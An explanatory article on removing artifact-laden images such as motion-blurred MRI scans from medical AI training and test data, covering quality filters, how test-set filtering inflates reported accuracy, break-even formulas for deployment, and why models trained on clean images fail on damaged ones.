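# Removing artifact-laden images from training data: what it costs when damaged images arrive in use

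## What are artifact-laden images, and why are they removed before training?

Developers train image-reading AI models by collecting images, attaching to each the answer they want (the label), and adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. Hospitals use these models to look for bleeding on brain scans or melanoma in pictures of skin. Many of the collected images contain artifacts, which are features that come from the way someone took, prepared or stored the image rather than from the thing pictured. Examples include motion blur, streaks around a metal implant on a CT scan, and a fold in the tissue on a microscope slide. An image is damaged if artifacts or poor technique hide or distort part of what the model needs, and clean if they don't.

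Before training, developers often filter the data by deleting images that a person or a program judged too poor in quality. Filtering changes the images the model learns from, but not the ones it receives in deployment, when it is used on new cases. Most experiments on how much this mismatch matters come from medicine.

### From the scanner to the ward

In the first half of 2020, an 83-year-old woman with impaired vision on her left side had an MRI scan at a Danish hospital for a suspected stroke. The scan had motion artifacts, and a commercial AI tool marked bleeding on it when there was none. It was one of 775 scans on which Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared the tool's reading with an expert's in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*. Motion artifacts appeared in 57 of the scans (7.4%).

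Head movement can cause artifacts in a structural brain MRI because the scan takes about five minutes. During that time, the scanner measures spatial frequencies (broad patterns and fine detail), which a computer combines into an image at the end. If the head moves partway through, the computer combines measurements taken with the head in different positions. The image can then show blurring, ghosting (faint repeated outlines) and fine concentric arcs (Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix, *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI*, 2026).

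Suppose a developer collects that hospital's scans to train a new tool. A reviewer sees the arcs in the woman's scan and deletes it, and the model trains on the remaining scans. The developer may add variety through augmentation, which means altering training images (rotating them, adding noise, sometimes adding simulated artifacts) so that the model learns to handle such changes. The developer then tests the model on scans held back from training. If those scans came from the same filtered pool, the test includes no restless patients either. After the hospital installs the tool, the next patient who cannot lie still produces a scan unlike those in the training set. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model trained on and those it receives later. The hospital can put a quality gate in front of the model to reject a poor image or request a new one. Without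 a gate, the model returns an answer for this scan as it would for any other.

How often this happens depends on the artifact prevalence, the share of images at deployment that are damaged, which varies a great deal with the patients. A motion rate of 7.4% of scans is low compared with the rates in *Clinical Impact of Ultrafast Cranial MRI Implementation in Children*, which found pronounced motion artifacts in 40.1% of 404 brain examinations of children under six, and in 56% of those of infants. Yet only one of the 404 examinations was too poor for a diagnosis, so the number of images with artifacts can be far higher than the number that are unusable.

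The Danish case does not show that filtering caused the false alarm, because Krag and colleagues compared one finished tool on scans with and without motion and did not vary its training data. Motion also destroys information that no choice of training data can restore, and that loss may have caused the false alarm instead. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the damaged images.

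### Reading the scores

The Danish results are a convenient place to meet the usual metrics. Accuracy is the share of all cases a reader gets right. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it flags, and specificity the share of healthy cases it clears. For hemorrhage (bleeding), the counts were these:

| Hemorrhage detection | Scans without motion artifacts | Scans with motion artifacts |
|---|---|---|
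| AI tool, accuracy | 633 of 718 (88.2%) | 38 of 57 (66.7%) |
| AI tool, sensitivity | 9 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| AI tool, specificity | 624 of 709 (88.0%) | 36 of 54 (66.7%) |
| Radiology reports, accuracy | 716 of 718 (99.7%) | 53 of 57 (93.0%) |
| Radiology reports, sensitivity | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| Radiology reports, specificity | 709 of 709 (100%) | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

False alarms account for nearly all of the tool's drop in accuracy on bleeding. It marked bleeding on a third of the motion-damaged scans that showed no bleeding. The sensitivity figures for damaged scans come from only three patients, so they are almost uninformative. The tool's accuracy also fell with motion for tumors and for strokes caused by a blocked vessel, but chance could explain those drops.

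Accuracy alone can be misleading here because only 12 of the 775 patients had a hemorrhage. A tool that never flagged one would have been right 98.5% of the time, much more often than the real tool.

Most models produce a score for each case, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes". The AUC doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can have a good AUC on damaged images and still produce more false alarms. If motion raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more healthy cases cross the threshold. For models that outline a region, such as a tumor, the common measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two areas.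 It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

### Four faults that get lumped together

"Bad data" can mean several things, and deleting it has different consequences in each case.

A mislabeled image may be perfectly sharp, because the fault is in the label. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had 933 medical crowd workers audit Fitzpatrick17k, a public set of 16,577 skin photographs sorted into 114 diagnoses. They estimated a label error rate of 32%. That figure is uncertain because people agreed less about wrong labels than about the other faults in the audit, but even half that rate would be high. Correcting the label, or dropping the image if nobody can, keeps a wrong answer out of training.

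An image of the wrong kind of object is easier for a person to spot. The audit classed 4% of Fitzpatrick17k as off-topic. The instructions for that category gave as examples X-rays, slides full of text, and fully clothed patients with no visible skin disease. Removing these images does not harm a model for skin photographs.

An artifact can sometimes predict the label. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drainage tube, so many X-rays of the condition show the tube, and a model can do well by finding tubes. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the condition is called a shortcut. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, the classifier CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothorax cases without a tube and notably better as the share with tubes rose. *Deep Learning-based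 Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a drainage tube, noting that about half of the pneumothorax images in an earlier study contained one. Text printed on the image, which unlike a tube is not a real object in the patient, can also act as a shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a model that learned to recognize frontal X-rays with the text left in and lost accuracy when the text was removed.

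A damaged image can have the right label and still shows the right object, but the damage makes the object harder to see. Deleting it removes training on a kind of image the model will receive again in use.

Not every artifact damages an image. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) labels seven artifacts, including hair, gel bubbles, ruler marks and dark corners, in three public collections of dermoscopic images, which are close-ups of skin taken through a lighted magnifier. In the largest collection, 19,000 images from ISIC-2019, hair appears in 56.8% and ruler marks in 20.3%. In a smaller one, PH2, dark corners appear in 92%, so deleting every image with an artifact would leave at most 8% of the collection. But the labels record only whether an artifact is present, not whether it does harm, so a single thin hair at the edge of the frame gets the same label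 as thick hair across the lesion.

### How filters score an image

The simplest way to filter images is to have people rate them. In the Danish study, two of five radiology residents graded each scan's sequences from 1 (no use for diagnosis) to 4 (no relevant artifacts) and noted any motion. Their agreement on motion was only 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual residents saw motion in 11% to 25% of the scans they read, although they did not all read the same scans. The 7.4% in the headline counts only the scans in which both readers agreed there was motion.

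Bricout and colleagues got steadier ratings from a six-step scale from "Clean" through "Barely noticeable" to "Unusable", with a separate grade for corruption unrelated to motion. Reliability was 0.88 on 50 scans rated by three people, though this is for the average of their ratings, a measure that is easier to score well on than a comparison of individual raters. They were strict, keeping 449 of the 4,079 available scans, because they wanted images of still heads to which they could add simulated motion of a known size.

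Programs are cheaper than people. A common approach to blur uses the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of brightness across and down the image:

$$\nabla^2 I = \frac{\partial^2 I}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 I}{\partial y^2}$$

The magnitude of an image's brightness gradient is large at edges, where brightness changes abruptly. Blur softens edges, so a blurred image scores low. A wavelet transform splits the image into layers of coarse and fine detail, and blur removes detail from the fine layers. The Fourier transform breaks the image into waves of different frequencies, and blur weakens the high-frequency waves.

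Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tried all of these on dermoscopic images. They had shown 270 images to six dermatologists, who found 18 of them blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose with confidence. The Laplacian and wavelet scores separated blurred images from good ones. The Fourier score did not, although it turned out to be good at finding lesions under hair. The team put the scores on a common scale, combined them into one, and looked at what happened as they moved the threshold below which an image counts as blurred:

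| Threshold | Blurred images flagged | Good images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 61.11% | 25.90% |
| −0.6 | 83.33% | 36.82% |

The middle column is based on 18 blurred images, so the rise from 61% to 83% represents only four images. The stricter threshold that catches those four also deletes another 11% of the good images. If 18 in 270 were the true rate of blur, a set of 1,000 images would contain about 67 blurred ones, and the stricter threshold would delete 56 of them along with about 344 good images. The true rate is probably lower, because Cino and colleagues stocked the 270 with cases that their models got wrong, and a lower rate would mean more good images deleted for each blurred one. Good images may be deleted because these scores measure fine detail rather than focus, so a smooth, pale lesion can score as blurred.

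Learned detectors replace the formula with a trained network. Some learn from human labels. For *Slice‐Wise Quality Assessment of High b Value Breast DWI*, readers marked artifacts on breast MRI slices whether or not the artifacts covered a lesion. Other detectors learn from artifacts added to clean images. In *An Unsupervised Approach for Artifact Severity Scoring in Multi-Contrast MR Images*, Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026) added noise, ghosting, uneven brightness or coarse resolution in known amounts to 297 good brain scans. They trained the network on sets of three images: a clean slice, a second clean slice, and the first slice with an artifact added. Training pushed the network to give the two clean slices similar scores and the damaged one a higher score, by a margin that grew with the artifact's severity.

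Someone still has to choose the cut-off. Hays and colleagues chose a score of 1 after looking at scans from a public dataset. They then found that 83% of 124 scans from a clinical trial scored above it, mostly because hospitals had acquired them in thick slices. They recommend reviewing or correcting such scans. A developer who used the same cut-off to delete them would discard most of the scans those hospitals produce.

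### Why developers filter

The usual argument for removing these images is that training adjusts a model to fit every example, and an image in which the lesion is invisible can only teach it to associate the label with something else. Cino and colleagues likewise say that poor training images can introduce noise and degrade the model, but they left retraining on a filtered set for later work, so their study does not test this claim.

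A stronger reason for removal is that when an expert cannot read an image, its label may be a guess. Krag and colleagues excluded any scan whose sequences were all too poor for the neuroradiologist to establish a reference answer. They seem to have had no alternative, since a test needs reference answers. This reason is weaker when the label comes from a source other than the image, such as a biopsy, because the label is then as reliable for a blurred photograph as for a sharp one.

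Saving computation is a weaker reason to remove these images than it seems. A smaller dataset takes less storage and less processing per pass, but developers of large models often fix the number of training steps in advance. In that case, deleting images changes what the model sees without shortening the run.

Ma, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *MedVTok*, trained that way, with about 100,000 steps in each of two stages. Their model is a tokenizer, which turns medical images into compact codes for other models to use. Filtering is current practice at the largest scale, and they used it to build a training set of 28,769,502 two-dimensional images and 70,144 three-dimensional scans. The team first dropped any 2D dataset with fewer than 9,000 images, partly to keep small benchmarks out of training and partly because small datasets add little relative to the work of integrating them. Automated quality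 filters then checked the 2D images, and people screened out tables and plots.

Those filters follow an earlier tokenizer, MedITok, whose cut-offs appear in *Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding* (2025). An image is removed if its range of pixel intensities is below 50, its shorter side is under 128 pixels, the standard deviation of its pixel values is below 10, or it contains three or fewer distinct values. Unrelated content is also removed, and the stated aim is data good enough for learning meaningful representations. These blunt rules mostly catch images that are nearly blank, tiny or not medical at all. The Danish woman's scan would very likely pass all of them, though a badly underexposed X-ray might not. Because "we filtered for quality" can describe anything from removing blank squares to keeping one scan in nine, a reader can't tell from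 the phrase alone whether a model has seen damaged images.

In 2020, Wang, Lei and colleagues surveyed 111 articles on models that produce one kind of scan from another, such as a CT image from an MRI, in *A review on medical imaging synthesis using deep learning*. Training sets of a few dozen patients were common, and data cleaning shrank them further by removing poor images and outliers. Most of the studies had excluded unusual cases. Wang and colleagues warned that such models can behave unpredictably on images very different from their training data. They gave the example of hip implants, which cause severe artifacts on both CT and MRI, and wrote that nobody had yet studied what happens when patients with implants are in the training or test data.

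## How can removing bad images raise the reported score without improving the model?

Deleting damaged images from the training set changes the model, but deleting them from the test set changes only its score. That score can rise for the same reason an exam average rises when the teacher drops the hardest questions. If a developer filters both sets, a reader can't tell how much of the rise comes from a better model.

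### Filtering the training set, the test set, or both

In *Rapid label-free identification of seven bacterial species*, researchers filtered only the training data. They filmed bacteria growing in tiny traps and trained networks to identify the species. They scored each training trap for steady growth without abrupt movements, and choosing traps by that score improved both their image and video networks. They did not apply the score to the test set, so the test stayed as hard as before and the improvement was in the models themselves.

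Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, filtered only the test data. Staff at ten Danish general practices photographed the retinas of people with type 2 diabetes, and a commercial AI tool checked the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels. The team compared the tool's results with an ophthalmology clinic's, first on all 336 images and then without the 62 that quality controllers had classed as ungradable. Sensitivity rose from 73.7% to 80.0% and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.84, though the tool's outputs were unchanged. Only 19 of the images showed disease, so differences this small could be due to chance.

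Krogh and colleagues reported both analyses, and meant the second to simulate a future service that screens out poor images. The tool they studied, however, never returned its "grey" result for insufficient quality on these images, so patients with ungradable photographs received an ordinary result. The lower figure therefore describes what happened in the clinics. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, which tested a similar system in Liberia, based its diagnostic figures on gradable images only.

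Developers usually clean a collection before they split it, so filtering both the training and test sets takes no extra effort. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* removed hospital X-rays with severe quality problems or incomplete records, then randomly split the remaining 12,396 images nine to one into training and test sets. *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Offline CNN Framework Utilizing Multi-View Chest X-Rays* used X-rays from a Nepali hospital's emergency department and intensive care unit, but excluded severely corrupted images and postoperative ones with extensive hardware artifacts from the whole study.

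Readers often can't tell which of these happened. *Distinguish the Value of the Benign Nevus and Melanomas Using Machine Learning*, a 2022 review, covered 29 studies of models for skin lesions. Six had excluded low-quality images, and the other 23 did not report image quality.

Cino and colleagues found poor images more often among the cases their models struggled to classify, so deleting such images from a test removes a disproportionate share of the errors. They give the usual reason for leaving them out, which is that poor images may interfere with a proper evaluation. That reason is fair when nobody can establish the right answer.

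### The deployment formula

If a share $p$ of the images at deployment are damaged, the model's accuracy there is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{deployment}} = (1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{damaged}}$$

Filtering damaged images out of the test set overstates accuracy by $p \times (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{damaged}})$, where $p$ is the share of images that are damaged and the two $A$ terms are the accuracies on clean and damaged images. The overstatement can therefore never exceed $p$. In the stroke scans of Krag and colleagues, 7.4% were damaged by motion, and the AI tool's accuracy on bleeding was 88.2% on the clean scans and 66.7% on the damaged ones, or 86.6% overall. Testing without the damaged scans would have overstated accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The hospital X-ray filter in the DeepSeek-powered system removed about 2.6% of the images, so it can't have inflated the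 test accuracy by more than about 2.6 points.

The problem is worse when filtering also changes the model. In an invented example, a model trained on all the images scores 90% on clean images and 75% on damaged ones. Trained only on clean images, it scores 91% and 60%. One in five images at deployment is damaged.

| | Tested on clean images only | Tested on all images, 20% damaged |
|---|---|---|
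| Trained on all images | 90% | 87% |
| Trained on clean images only | 91% | 84.8% |

A team that used to train and test on all its images, and now removes damaged images from both sets, sees its score rise from 87% to 91%. Three of those four points come from the easier test and one from better performance on clean images. In deployment, accuracy falls from 87% to 84.8%. The team calculated both scores correctly, but it tested the two models on different sets of images.

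Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026), in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, make this comparison with real data. They recommend deleting poor images from both sets, and tested this on traffic signs and everyday objects under blur, dirty lenses, snow and other conditions. Average accuracy on signs was 93.8% with filtering and 77.5% without. On objects it was 84.9% and 77%. Their method tries a series of quality thresholds and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is a batch of images held back for such choices. But each threshold also filters the validation set, so a stricter one can score higher because the remaining images are easier to classify. The only limit on this is a minimum share of images to keep.

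For blurred signs, the best-performing threshold kept 20% of the images used for development. The filtered model classified 91.3% of the remaining test images correctly, compared with 86.9% of all test images for the unfiltered model. If filtering also removed 80% of the test images, the filtered model would have to classify 85.8% of the discarded ones correctly to match the unfiltered model's overall accuracy. Kaur and colleagues don't report its accuracy on those images.

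Most of the average gain on signs comes from snow, where the unfiltered model scored 0.7% and the filtered model scored 95.1%. Guessing among 14 kinds of sign would give about 7%, so a score as low as 0.7% looks more like a failed training run than a hard set of images. Across the other five conditions, filtering raised the average from 92.9% to 93.6%.

### When filtering pays

Let $g$ be the points that filtering the training set gains on clean images and $l$ the points it loses on damaged ones. The change in accuracy at deployment is

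$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l = g - p\,(g+l)$$

This is positive only when

$$p < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

In the invented case, filtering gains 1 point on clean images and loses 15 on damaged ones, so it helps only if fewer than 6.25% (1 in 16) of the images at deployment are damaged. At 20%, the change is 1 − 0.2 × 16, the loss of 2.2 points in the table. The result depends heavily on $l$, the loss on damaged images. If filtering had lost only 3 points on them, the break-even prevalence would have been 25%, and the team would have been right to filter. If it had lost nothing on them, any gain on clean images would make filtering worthwhile at any prevalence below 100%.

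A developer needs three numbers for this calculation, and a test on clean images supplies only $g$.

### Why cross-validation does not reveal the loss

Cross-validation is the standard way to get a trustworthy score from limited data. The developer divides the dataset into, say, five parts (folds), trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each fold has served as the test set, then averages the results, so every image is used to test a model that never trained on it.

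Cross-validation guards against a model that has memorized its training data, but it does nothing about images missing from the dataset. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain in their tutorial, *Model validation in machine learning*, that the goal is to estimate the average error over the cases a model will meet in deployment, and that held-out data can do this only if they reasonably represent those cases. In a filtered dataset every fold is clean, so every fold estimates $A_{\text{clean}}$, the score on clean images. More folds or repetitions produce a steadier estimate of the same wrong quantity. Baygin and colleagues make that point about a related mistake. When recordings from one patient end up on both sides of the split, the scores can agree closely with each other and still measure performance on an easier task.

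An inflated score would matter less if the better model still scored higher. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) distinguishes overstating a model's performance in use from choosing the wrong model. Deployment can be much harder than validation without harming the choice, provided the models keep roughly the same order. If the order changes, precise validation doesn't help. The order does change in the invented case, where the filtered model leads by 1 point on clean images but trails by 2.2 points in use.

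Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Segmentation of Medial Temporal Lobe Subregions*, came close to choosing a model on this kind of evidence. Researchers want software that can outline and measure parts of the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, because some of them shrink early in Alzheimer's disease. The training set was 25 people, most with good scans, for whom experts had outlined these parts by hand. The test set was another 172 people, not selected for image quality. One researcher rated the left and right regions of every brain from 1 to 9, with the two sets shuffled together. Three of the 50 training regions (6%) were poor, compared with 113 of the 344 test regions (33%).

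Li and colleagues trained two models on the same 25 people. One used only the main scan, a detailed type that is prone to blur and signal loss in this part of the brain. The other also used three more types of scan, and during training the team randomly replaced some of the scans with noise so that the model would learn to use all of them. In cross-validation, the models' average Dice scores differed by at most 0.021 in any subregion, and the single-scan model scored slightly higher in one. On the test set, a rater who did not know which model had produced which outline judged 36 of the single-scan model's outlines bad and one of the other model's. Li and colleagues write that cross-validation alone would have led them to conclude that the extra scans brought no benefit.

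Suppose two models do equally well on good regions, but one scores 0.2 Dice higher on poor regions. Its average lead is 0.012 when 6% of regions are poor, which is easy to dismiss, but 0.066 when 33% are poor.

The team could not compute Dice scores on the test set because it had no hand-drawn outlines, and the count of bad outlines depends on one person's judgment. Other checks support the same conclusion. In 29 people scanned twice, the multi-scan model measured volumes more consistently, and the single-scan model's inconsistencies were mainly in poor images. The study shows that a clean sample hid a large difference between the two models, but it does not test whether adding poor scans to training would have helped, because both models learned from the same mostly clean set.

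Li and colleagues explain that outlining poor scans by hand was impractical or impossible. The need for labels can therefore filter a dataset even when no one removes images to raise the score, as no one did in this study. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes the same difficulty in lending, hiring and healthcare, where outcomes exist only for the people someone chose to approve, hire or test.

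If some damaged images remain in the labeled data, a developer can score them separately and weight the result by how common such images are in use, though three poor regions are far too few for that. If none remain, weighting cannot recover $A_{\text{damaged}}$, the performance on damaged images. Cross-validation can still measure the performance lost to filtering if the developer filters only the training folds and leaves damaged images in the test folds. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation* takes this approach, and also warns that datasets cleaned for competitions make reported performance artificially high.

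### Unequal errors and unequal hospitals

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so it can make damaged images look easy to classify. In the retinal study, the AI was right on 58 of the 62 ungradable images (94%), but on only 242 of the other 274 (88%). Nearly all the ungradable images came from eyes without retinopathy, and the AI classified most of them as healthy. The specialists' examination found retinopathy in four, and the AI missed two of those.

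The formula for accuracy also works for sensitivity if $p$ is the share of *diseased* cases whose images are damaged. In Krogh and colleagues' data, that share is 4 of 19. Sensitivity was 80% on gradable images and 50% on ungradable ones, which gives a weighted average of 73.7%, the figure they reported. The overall AUC is not a weighted average of the AUCs for the two groups, because it also compares diseased cases in damaged images with healthy cases in clean ones.

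Suppose a missed case does ten times the harm of a false alarm. The ungradable images produced two misses and two false alarms, an average harm of 0.35 per image. The gradable ones produced three misses and 29 false alarms, or 0.22 per image. If both errors count equally, the order reverses, with 0.06 for the ungradable images and 0.12 for the gradable ones. The reversal depends on just two missed cases among the ungradable images, too few to establish how this tool behaves on poor images.

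The break-even calculation can also account for how much harm each error does. If each error that filtering adds on damaged images does three times the harm of each error it prevents on clean ones, the hypothetical loss of 15 counts as 45, and filtering reduces total harm only when fewer than 1 in 46 images in use (about 2.2%) are damaged.

The share of bad images also differs between hospitals, even for the same patients. Brender, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting ADC Map Quality from T2-Weighted MRI*, studied men who had a prostate MRI at one of 62 outside institutions and another at the researchers' own center. A radiologist rated 15% of the outside T2 scans (a standard anatomical type) unsatisfactory, but only 3% of the center's. With the invented gain and loss, filtering would raise accuracy by about half a point at the center and lower it by 1.4 points across the outside institutions.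 The center could truthfully report that filtering helped, but an outside clinic that installed its model would get worse results than with an unfiltered one. For ADC maps, which show how freely water moves through tissue, the rates were 25% outside and 8% at the center, so the same filter would lower accuracy at both.

Even at one site, $p$ depends on who judges the images. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, which sampled 4,537 retinal photographs from 45 sites, the software classed 20.9% as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders classed 13.1% that way. A stricter judge raises $p$ but also adds less damaged images to the damaged group, which will usually raise $A_{\text{damaged}}$. So $p$ and $A_{\text{damaged}}$ have to come from the same judge, using the same cut-off.

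## Why does a model trained on clean images fail on damaged ones?

Some of a model's errors on damaged images happen because the damage removed information the model needed. Others come from how the model learned, and there are several reasons to expect more of these when the training set contains only clean images.

### Training leaves some behavior to chance

Training changes a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) only where a change affects the error on the training images. Suppose a very simple model scores brain scans for bleeding as

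$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the brightness of a suspicious spot and $x_2$ is the strength of any motion arcs. The model reports bleeding if $s$ is above a threshold. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. If every training scan is clean, $x_2$ is always 0, and $w_2$ keeps the random value it started with. If that value is 0.8, a scan with arcs of strength 5 gets 4 extra points toward bleeding, which may cause a false alarm. If it is −0.8, the scan loses 4 points, and the model may miss a real bleed. The two versions give identical answers on clean scans, so no test on clean scans can tell them apart.

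A real network has no separate input for motion arcs, so the arcs trigger detectors it developed for other purposes, such as finding the edge of a lesion. The direction of the resulting errors is still hard to predict.

Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, found errors in both directions. They started with a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, and trained it further on 5,286 X-rays from a Taiwanese hospital. They then tested it on 640 other X-rays and on altered copies of the same 640. The counts below follow from the rates they report:

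| Version of the test X-rays | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Blurred | 76.3% | 27 | 125 |
| Strongest gray noise | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

The network was almost equally accurate on the four altered versions, but blur multiplied false alarms by five, while contrast enhancement multiplied missed fractures by five. Which error is more common can also change with the strength of a single distortion. At the second-strongest JPEG setting, the network missed 54 fractures and raised 35 false alarms.

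Contrast enhancement is a surprising item on this list, because it can make X-rays easier for people to read. Lin and colleagues think enhancement may obscure the contrast along the fracture line. They advise using it only with networks trained on images enhanced in the same way.

### Models rely on detail that damage destroys

Mild blur cut the scaphoid network's accuracy from 92.0% to 84.2%. Noise caused a similar drop only when it altered the images much more. On a common similarity index, where 1 means identical, the blurred copies averaged 0.98 and the noisy ones 0.89. Blur was probably so harmful because a scaphoid fracture can be a faint line, which even mild blur may erase.

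Better training might help if the sign of disease is still visible and the model was relying on something more fragile. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for such reliance in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. A nonrobust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make it indicate a different label. People generally can't recognize these patterns.

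The team trained a network on each of five medical datasets. They then altered the training images it had classified correctly, changing no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, until the network gave a randomly chosen answer, which became the image's new label. To a specialist, the new dataset would look like the old one with the wrong labels, because only the fragile patterns matched the new labels. A new network trained on this dataset still scored 59.2% on ordinary tissue images with their correct labels, where guessing would give 11%. On pneumonia X-rays it scored 81.6%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores are averages across the classes, so common classes don't dominate. The fragile patterns therefore carry information about the correct label.

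Mouton and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which penalizes a network when tiny changes of this kind alter its output. This discourages it from using fragile patterns. They tested the networks on clean images and on MedMNIST-C, a public collection of the same images with simulated blur, noise, compression and other faults:

| Images and training method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
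|---|---|---|
| Tissue, ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue, adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial training | 72.6% | 60.9% |

On corrupted retinal scans, the ordinary network barely beat the 25% that guessing would give. It could still be the better choice for a clinic with few damaged images. The break-even formula for filtering also applies here, with ordinary training replacing filtering. The ordinary network does better overall if fewer than about 37% of tissue images, or 24% of retinal scans, are damaged in these ways.

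Training on clean images doesn't discourage a network from relying on fragile patterns, because those patterns work on nearly every clean image. Training on damaged images might, because a network that relied on fragile patterns would get more of the damaged images wrong. Mouton and colleagues did not test this by adding or removing damaged images. They also used only 32-by-32-pixel images and one type of network, and pneumonia X-rays were an exception to their result on corrupted images. Adversarial training also gives a network practice with altered images, so the improvement may not come entirely from avoiding fragile patterns.

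### Rare images teach the model about similar ones

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to keep odd examples. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, differ by species, viewpoint and setting. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a "long tail". As a result, some subpopulations appear only once in a training set and others not at all.

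Feldman measures how far a model memorizes the label of image $i$ by comparing training with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

If a model gets an image right in 95% of training runs that include it and 20% of those that don't, the value is 0.75.

Suppose a training set of $n$ images contains only one image of some unusual type. If that type makes up about 1 in $n$ of all images, more will probably turn up in use, and memorizing the label will help with them. If the type is far rarer, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a model must memorize both kinds to do well on the types that recur.

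Feldman turns this into a lower bound on error:

$$\text{expected error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off images not fitted}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in training. In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 images come from 50,000 possible subpopulations, and the $k$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. About 17% of the images are then the only example of their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples adds about 7 percentage points.

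Feldman's argument also applies to quality filters, though he wasn't writing about them, because a model can't learn from a deleted image. Motion in a brain scan isn't especially rare, but motion combined with a particular disease can be. Only 3 of the 775 Danish stroke scans had both motion artifacts and bleeding, and a filter for motion would remove all three.

The argument weakens if the labels are unreliable. Feldman assumes that an image's label is more likely to be right than any other label. The smaller that difference in likelihood, the less accuracy a model loses by not fitting the label. Deleting a scan so blurred that its label is a guess should therefore reduce accuracy very little.

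Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on standard image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. For every image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. This avoided retraining a network without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

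About 32% of the training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. In 1,641 pairs of a memorized training image and a test image, including the training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by an estimated 15 points or more. These pairs involved 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two photographs looked alike.

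Deleting the most-memorized third of the data lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points more than deleting a random third. But for the test images in those pairs, deleting a single training image could matter a lot. The heavily memorized images were a mix of unusual examples and mislabeled ones or outliers, not a set of damaged images, so the experiment supports Feldman's theory but doesn't measure how much a quality filter would reduce accuracy. Memorization mattered much less for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety.

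*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that studies of language support the theory, but warns that memorizing can reduce accuracy when the data are very noisy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorizing rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. If that holds for medical scans, motion-damaged scans of healthy people could help a model read motion-damaged scans of people with bleeding.

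### Tolerance of one distortion may not carry over

Keeping some noisy images in the training data may not teach a model to cope with poor quality in general. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on one distortion of everyday images outperformed people on that distortion but did very poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not prepare them for noise that changes every pixel by a random amount.

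Mouton and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with blur, compression and other faults in most datasets, even though the training did not include those faults. The transfer was incomplete, since accuracy on tissue images still fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. A developer who keeps noisy scans but deletes motion-damaged ones therefore can't assume that the model will be accurate on scans damaged by motion.

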